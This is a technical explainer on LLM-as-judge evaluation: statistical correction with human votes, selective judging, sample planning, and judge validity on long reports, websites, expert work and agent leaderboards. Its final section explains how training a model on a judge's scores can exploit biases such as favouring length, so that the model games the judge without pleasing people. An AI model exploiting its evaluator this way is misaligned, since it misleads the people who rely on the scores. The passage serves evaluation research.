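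The proof assumes that people label a random sample, that each human or judge verdict has two possible values, and that the estimate is unbiased and uses only the verdicts, not the content of the prompts. Under these assumptions, Dorner and colleagues also proved that weighted prediction-powered inference is the best possible method.

The condition g ≤ s often fails for preference votes, because two evenly matched models each win about 50% of their battles and almost any useful judge agrees with people more often than that. The factor-of-two limit then doesn't apply, but the limit based on correlation still does. To more than double the value of the votes, the judge must agree with people on over 85% of comparisons between evenly matched models.

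Judges can also exceed the limit when judging is much easier than doing the task, when developers have enough data to train a specialised judge, or when the model is weak. If the judge makes only half as many errors as the model, the maximum multiplier rises from two to four. In tests on MMLU, the multiplier exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it came close to two for some models but never reached it.

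Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped consistently in the MMLU tests. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the multiplier was slightly above two for Llama 3 70B, which is about five points less accurate than the judge, but stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5. The limit depends on how good the judge is relative to the model, so better judges won't raise it if the models they judge improve just as much.

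### Sending uncertain comparisons to people

Correcting an average doesn't show which individual verdicts are wrong. A developer who needs reliable individual verdicts, for example as training data, can use selective judging, which means accepting only the judge's high-confidence verdicts and sending the rest to people.

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) measures the judge's uncertainty by showing it each pair of answers in both orders and averaging the two probabilities it gives to the same answer. If the judge gives answer A a 90% chance of being better in one order and 30% in the other, the average is 60%. The judge therefore has no firm preference, even though it was confident in the first order.

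The next step is to decide how sure is sure enough. The method compares the judge's verdicts with human votes on a calibration set and chooses the loosest cutoff that satisfies

errors among accepted verdicts ≤ α × (number of accepted verdicts) − 1

where α is the highest acceptable error rate. With α at 10% and 500 accepted verdicts, the judge may have made at most 49 errors. Subtracting one allows for the possibility that the next verdict is wrong. If the new comparisons are like those in the calibration set, the expected error rate among accepted verdicts is at most 10%.

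Badshah and colleagues tested this on 2,000 comparisons from each of three collections, excluding ties, and used half for calibration. RewardBench contains answer pairs for testing models that score answers. The table shows the share of verdicts accepted with α at 10%.

| Judge | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25% | 59% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54% | 94% | 58% |

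The error rate among accepted verdicts was just under 10% in every case. Without the option to abstain, the two judges were wrong on 25% and 20% of the Arena comparisons. With α at a stricter 5%, though, they could accept only 2% and 7% of the MT-Bench comparisons. The method also needs the judge's probabilities, which some companies don't provide for their models.

Selective judging takes more human votes than necessary to estimate a win rate. With the Llama judge, people would have to decide about 4,200 of 10,000 Arena comparisons, while a few hundred votes on a random sample are enough for a useful correction. Dropping the uncertain comparisons would bias the result, because a model may do better on easy comparisons than on hard ones. The accepted verdicts can also be biased. If 58% of the verdicts are accepted, 10% of those are wrong and every error favours A, A's win rate will be almost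 six points too high even after people decide the rest. The guarantee is also an average over all comparisons, so the error rate may be much higher for a particular model or topic.

A compromise is to have people vote on some comparisons of every kind, but on a larger share of those where the judge is unreliable. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes such a design with two stages, in which the judge rates everything and people rate a subsample. Each human vote must then be weighted by the inverse of the comparison's chance of selection, so a vote on a comparison with a 10% chance counts ten times.

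Collecting more votes where the judge is less reliable may help only a little. Suppose the judge agrees with people on 90% of one half of the comparisons and 60% of the other. For the simple correction, it is best to collect twice as many votes on the second half. With 400 votes in total, this lowers the standard error from 2.5 points, under an even split, to 2.4. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends starting with a simple human sample organised by the judge's scores, and adding further correction or adaptation only if it improves the result enough to justify its full cost.

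### How to plan the human sample

A developer who wants to correct a judge's win rates could collect the human votes as follows:

1. Decide which prompts, models and voters the result should represent.
2. Collect about 100 pilot votes and use them to choose a judge and its instructions. Set these votes aside afterwards, because the judge that did best on them was probably also lucky.
3. Draw the main sample at random from the comparisons that the judge will decide. If voters skip long or difficult ones, the sample is no longer random.
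4. Give people and the judge the same question and the same options, including ties. Hide the model names and the judge's verdict, which could sway people's votes.
5. Run the judge on the main sample in exactly the same way as on the large set, then calculate the weighted correction.

The *Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) treats the human votes used to choose judges, fit the correction and check the result as one budget. A developer who compares many judges therefore has fewer votes left to fit the correction.

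The size of the main sample depends on the gap the developer wants to detect. By the earlier formula, detecting a win rate δ away from 50% with 80% power takes about 1.96/δ² decisive comparisons when only human votes are used. Adding a judge with far more verdicts than there are human votes multiplies the number of human comparisons needed by 1 − ρ².

| True win rate | Human votes alone | Judge with 70% agreement | Judge with 80% agreement | Judge with 90% agreement |
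|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 165 | 125 | 70 |
| 55% | 780 | 660 | 500 | 280 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 4,100 | 3,100 | 1,800 |

A pilot of 100 votes gives only a rough idea of which column applies. If the judge agrees with people on 80 of them, its true agreement rate could be from about 72% to 88%, and detecting a 55% win rate could take between 330 and 630 votes. Planning for 630 is safer.

These numbers are for one pair of models. To compare 20 models with a baseline at 500 votes each, people would have to cast 10,000 votes, or nearly 16,000 without the judge. Sharing one human sample among all the models would require far fewer votes, but it would bring back the problem of error rates that differ between models.

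Fiedler recommends stating whether a published result is corrected, by what method, and whether each model had its own human sample. The report should also give the size of that sample, the judge's error rates for each model, and confidence intervals that include the uncertainty from the human votes. Publishing the result from the human votes alone is also useful, because readers can then see how much the judge's verdicts changed it. If the judge's error rates are high or differ a lot between models, the developer should make a weaker claim rather than look for the method that gives the most favourable result.

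Developers need new human votes when they add a model, because the judge may treat its answers differently, and when they change the prompts or the people whose preferences the result should represent. They don't need new votes to add a judge, because they can run it on comparisons that people have already judged. Developers can also send a small random share of new comparisons to people to check whether the bias has changed, but this detects only large changes. If the judge agrees with people 80% of the time and there are 200 votes in each of two periods, the bias would have to change by about 12 percentage points for developers to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

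## Does a judge validated on chat stay valid for long, expert and agentic work?

Researchers measure how often a judge agrees with people on one set of prompts, models and voters, then use the judge on others. For example, in July 2026 Arena began ranking models with reward models based on millions of its users' votes, according to its *Product Changelog*. This works only if a judge fitted to past votes also predicts future ones.

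A judge validated on chat may not stay valid if outputs become much longer or take expert knowledge to assess. It may also become less reliable if the models it compares get better or closer in quality, if its developer releases a new version, or if developers train their models to score well with it. In recent tests on long reports, websites and professional work, judges agreed with people on roughly 55% to 70% of comparisons on average, less often than they usually do on chat answers.

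### Long reports

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested judges on outputs that average about 9,250 tokens (roughly 7,000 English words), compared with 194 tokens in MT-Bench and 446 in JudgeBench. Their benchmark, LongJudgeBench, combines six data sets with expert judgments. They built one themselves, which contains 640 research reports in English and Chinese with their original tables, figures and layout.

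Each judge received the output alone, with a rubric, or with a reference such as a correct answer or an expert's report. The table shows how often their verdicts matched the experts', averaged over eight judges (seven models, one of them in two modes).

| Task | Output alone | With rubric | With reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports, plain text | 55% | 71% | 63% |
| Research reports, original layout | 42% | 48% | 42% |
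| Scientific surveys, structure | 55% | 62% | 61% |
| Scientific surveys, content | 58% | 49% | 54% |
| Creative writing | 58% | 58% | not tested |
| Whether a long solution's final answer is correct | 55% | 55% | 82% |
| Medical reviews, insight | 52% | 48% | 50% |

Some figures can fall below 50% because of the scoring. A judge's verdict counted as correct only if it matched the experts' verdict exactly, including ties. A missing verdict counted as wrong, for example when the text exceeded the judge's input limit.

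References raised accuracy on checking final answers by 27 points, which accounts for about three-quarters of their average gain across tasks. Rubrics helped a lot with plain-text research reports but made no difference to creative writing. The best combination, Qwen3-Max with references, averaged 67%. The test included no Claude or Gemini models, and its newest OpenAI model was GPT-5.2, so the leading judges of late 2026 may do better.

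Length alone doesn't explain the low accuracy. When Chen and colleagues sorted each data set by length, four of the stronger judges were generally less accurate on longer outputs in three of the six sets. On creative writing, some of these judges were more accurate on longer pieces.

Judges sometimes gave high scores to reports that covered a topic broadly but barely answered the question. One user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation was uncertain. The response was a report of about 12,000 tokens on simulation software and related topics, with only a few sentences on the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. Few chat answers are long enough to hide such an omission, so validating a judge on chat would rarely reveal this fault.

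Answer order also mattered more for pairs of medical reviews, where swapping the order changed the verdict in 21% to 56% of cases, depending on the judge. In Norman and colleagues' tests, swapping changed the median judge's verdict on 9% of MT-Bench comparisons.

### Websites that people try out

*Interaction-as-a-Judge* had an AI agent use each website first, so that the judge would have some of the information voters get from using it. The agent looks at the screen, clicks or types, and looks again, for up to 30 actions. The judge then receives the recording and the code, and predicts which of two sites an Arena user preferred.

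Gemini 3 Flash judged the 6,858 pairs with 65.6% accuracy from the code alone, 67.6% with a screenshot, and 69.1% with the recording. GPT 5.6 Luna did no better with the recordings than without them. A reward model trained on 20,160 earlier votes improved from 68.2% to about 70%, and the websites it was tested on were newer than those it had learned from.

By comparison, the two judges that Badshah and colleagues tested on Arena chat battles were right 75% and 80% of the time, also with ties excluded. The judges' difficulty with websites may not be the only reason for the gap, because the two studies used different models and people may also agree less with each other about websites.

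Using the site helped the judge more with finding faults than with predicting preferences. In a separate test, the judge had to decide whether games met 412 requirements, such as letting the player stand on platforms. The researchers took the requirements from users' complaints and checked the labels by hand. A judge that only read the code recognised 63.0% of the broken features, and one that also played the game recognised 71.1%. Both recognised just over 90% of the working ones. The gain on broken features was therefore about eight points, compared with at most 3.5 on preferences.

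### What people want from a data analysis

On DSArena, Sun and colleagues' voting site, 779 users cast 2,038 votes comparing pairs of analyses of their own data. Of the votes that included reasons, 61% mentioned completeness, 48% accuracy and 32% better charts. After adjustment for the models and other features, analyses with more figures, more tables and longer running times were more likely to win, while extra words made no clear difference.

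The three automated judges agreed with the users on 66% to 67% of the 500 pairs. The judges' rankings of the 12 models correlated with the users' ranking at only 0.46 to 0.64. Random variation accounts for some of this low correlation, since each model appeared in only about 83 comparisons on average.

The judges may sometimes have been right when they disagreed with users. In 37 pairs, all three judges thought that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. The judges chose the report they considered more correct in 68% to 78% of these pairs, while users chose it in 41%. The sample is small, and the judges themselves decided which report was more correct. But in one analysis of survival times, two judges gave sound statistical reasons for rejecting the report the user had preferred. One reason was that a non-significant difference doesn't prove two groups are the same.

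A hospital that will act on such results would therefore do better to compare the judge's verdicts with those of statisticians who have checked a sample of the analyses than with users' votes.

### Expert prompts and professional work

Models that are level on ordinary prompts can be far apart on difficult ones. Arena's Expert ranking uses the 5.5% of prompts that show the most specific and deepest reasoning. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares scores on these and on general prompts in December 2025:

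| Model | General prompts | Expert prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | 1465 | 1440 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1460 | 1545 |

The two models were practically tied on general prompts, but Claude led by 105 points on expert prompts, which corresponds to a win rate of about 65%. LMArena attributes such gaps to experts' higher standards. But it identifies expert prompts by their content, not by the writer's qualifications, so harder questions could produce the same gap even if the voters were no stricter.

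An overall agreement rate is a poor measure of a judge's performance on a group as small as expert prompts. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 82% of ordinary prompts and 60% of expert ones. Its overall rate would still be 81%. A random sample of 1,000 votes would contain only about 55 on expert prompts, too few to measure agreement on them to within ten percentage points. A developer who cares about expert work needs a separate sample of human votes on expert prompts.

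Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected such a sample for *GDPval*, a benchmark from OpenAI. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations and take a professional seven hours on average. The output is usually a document, spreadsheet, slide deck or other file. For 220 of the tasks, professionals in the same occupation ranked work by models and by a human expert without being told which was which. Each comparison took them more than an hour.

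OpenAI also trained a model to make these comparisons. It agreed with the professionals 66% of the time, while they agreed with each other 71% of the time. The five-point gap understates how far the grader falls short of the experts, because disagreement among the experts narrows it. If experts differ from the majority independently, these rates imply that each expert picks the more popular answer about 82% of the time and the grader picks it about 75% of the time.

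The grader would also save little expert time. Detecting a 55% win rate takes about 780 comparisons, or at least 780 hours of expert work. If outputs are evenly matched and there are no ties, the verdicts of a judge with 66% agreement correlate with the experts' at 0.32. Combining the two sets of verdicts, as described in the previous section, would reduce the expert work by at most 10%, to about 700 hours.

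Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider the grader a full substitute for experts, and it doesn't cover all 220 tasks. They measured its agreement on the models of 2025, when the best one tested, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert's work in 47.6% of comparisons. Today's models are much stronger, and their mistakes may be harder to spot. A judge often fails to recognise a correct answer it couldn't have produced itself, as Krumdick and colleagues found with finance questions, so we can't assume that the 66% agreement still holds for today's models.

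### Agents without a side-by-side vote

People can compare two chat answers in a minute or two, but an agent may work with one person for hundreds of turns. Few users would do the same job twice with two agents just to vote, so Arena has ranked agents from single sessions since June 2026, in a leaderboard called Agent Arena.

At launch, Arena scored five signals:

- whether the user clicked to confirm that the task had succeeded
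- whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaints
- whether the agent fixed a mistake after the user corrected it
- how many tries it took to recover from a failed command
- whether it tried to use a tool that didn't exist

Arena also records whether users download the agent's files, but downloads were not one of the five scored signals. By November 2026, Arena had dropped the signal for nonexistent tools from the index and made some changes to how it calculated the other four, which it weighted equally.

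The method randomly assigns a model to each session, so every model should receive the same mix of easy and hard tasks, and of strict and lenient users. A model's effect on a signal is its average result minus the average across all models. If users confirm success in 62% of one model's tasks and the average is 56%, the effect is +6 points. If its effects on the other three signals are +4, 0 and −2, its overall score is the average of the four, +2. Adding a strong model raises the average across models and so lowers every other model's score.

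These signals avoid asking users for a second opinion they can't give, but each has its own bias. A user who leaves without clicking gives no approval or disapproval, and users may be more likely to do this after a bad session. Random assignment can't correct for that, because the model affects who stays to answer.

Arena found a similar problem with its correction signal. The original version counted only the turns after a user had corrected the agent, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit. In September 2026 Arena began scoring every turn it could assess, which also rewards models for getting things right the first time.

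### When the judge changes

On 12 October 2026, Arena replaced the simple rules behind its signal for failed commands with a language model. The rules were meant to identify commands that failed because of the agent's mistake, but they sometimes counted a correct test or an empty search as a failure, and missed errors hidden inside a chain of commands. The language model assesses each command's purpose, its outcome and the cause of any error.

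Many models' scores moved, but it isn't clear how much of that came from the new judge, because Arena changed the score's formula on the same day. The score used to measure how long an agent took to recover from a failure, and now it measures failures per command. The changelog describes the new detection as more accurate, but gives no rate of agreement with human labels and refers readers to another page for the technical details.

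Users may never notice that a command failed, or why, so their preference votes would be the wrong check for this judge, which has to decide both. Programmers could instead label a random sample of commands, including some that the judge had passed, to find failures it missed.

The sample should also cover each agent separately. Suppose two agents both fail on 3% of commands, and the judge catches 90% of those failures. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of the first agent's good commands, that agent's reported failure rate will be 4.6%. Suppose the second agent runs more tests that are supposed to produce errors, so the judge wrongly flags 4% of its good commands. Its reported rate will be 6.6%, and it will rank below the first agent even though both fail equally often.

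A newer or more powerful version of a judge isn't necessarily better. When Chen and colleagues turned on extended reasoning in Qwen3-32B, its average accuracy on LongJudgeBench fell from 57.6% to 52.5%, although it improved on research reports with their original layout. Developers should therefore check each new version against the human votes they already have and use it to rescore old models. Otherwise, they may mistake a change in the judge for a change in the models.

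### Training a model to please the judge

Training a model on a judge's scores strengthens any feature that raises the score, whether or not people value it.

A small bias can then have a large effect. Suppose people care only about quality, while a judge adds 0.3 to an answer's log-odds of winning for every 500 extra words. If two equally good answers differ by 100 words, the judge picks the longer one 51.5% of the time, a bias hardly anyone would notice. If training makes a model write 1,000 more words without improving its answers, the judge will prefer the new version 65% of the time, while people would still be evenly split.

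*Interaction-as-a-Judge* includes an experiment in which researchers trained two copies of Qwen-3.5-9B to build websites, using about 14,000 prompts and a different judge for each copy. Both judges were reward models trained on human votes. One read only the code, and the other saw only recordings of the sites in use.

Each copy scored higher than the other when judged by the reward model it had trained on. The copy trained on recordings wrote 35.7% less code, and 88.5% of its websites built successfully, compared with 81.3% for the other copy. The researchers point out that reward models that read code are known to favour longer code. They had removed broken websites from the voting data, so neither reward model had seen any during training. The researchers therefore had to add a separate penalty for sites that didn't build or display. Measuring agreement with the cleaned votes could not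 have shown how the reward models would score broken sites.

The copy trained on recordings also gained 6.7 points in win rate over the original model, counting only sites that worked. The researchers estimate that this would equal more than 50 points on Arena's leaderboard. However, another automated judge made the comparison, and its calibration to Arena's data may not hold for a model trained this way. The experiment shows that a model can improve more on one judge's score than on another's, but it doesn't show which of the two copies people would prefer.

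To answer that question, developers need to measure the judge's bias again, with new votes that compare the trained model's outputs with those of the version before training. Repeating the original validation wouldn't help, because an unchanged judge will agree with the old votes exactly as often as before, however much the trained model has learned to exploit it.

In the example of the longer answers, the judge reports a 65% win rate and people report 50%. If the judge and people disagree on 30% of 200 shared comparisons, that 15-point difference has a standard error of about 3.7 points, so it would be easy to detect. Detecting a five-point difference reliably would take closer to 1,000 votes.

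Patwardhan and colleagues ran this kind of check after changing GPT-5's instructions rather than its training. They told it to inspect its files for layout errors, which removed stray black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs. When professionals judged the new work, GPT-5's win rate rose by five points. A developer who retrains the judge on such votes will need new ones for the next version of the model, because the judge will already have learned from the old ones.
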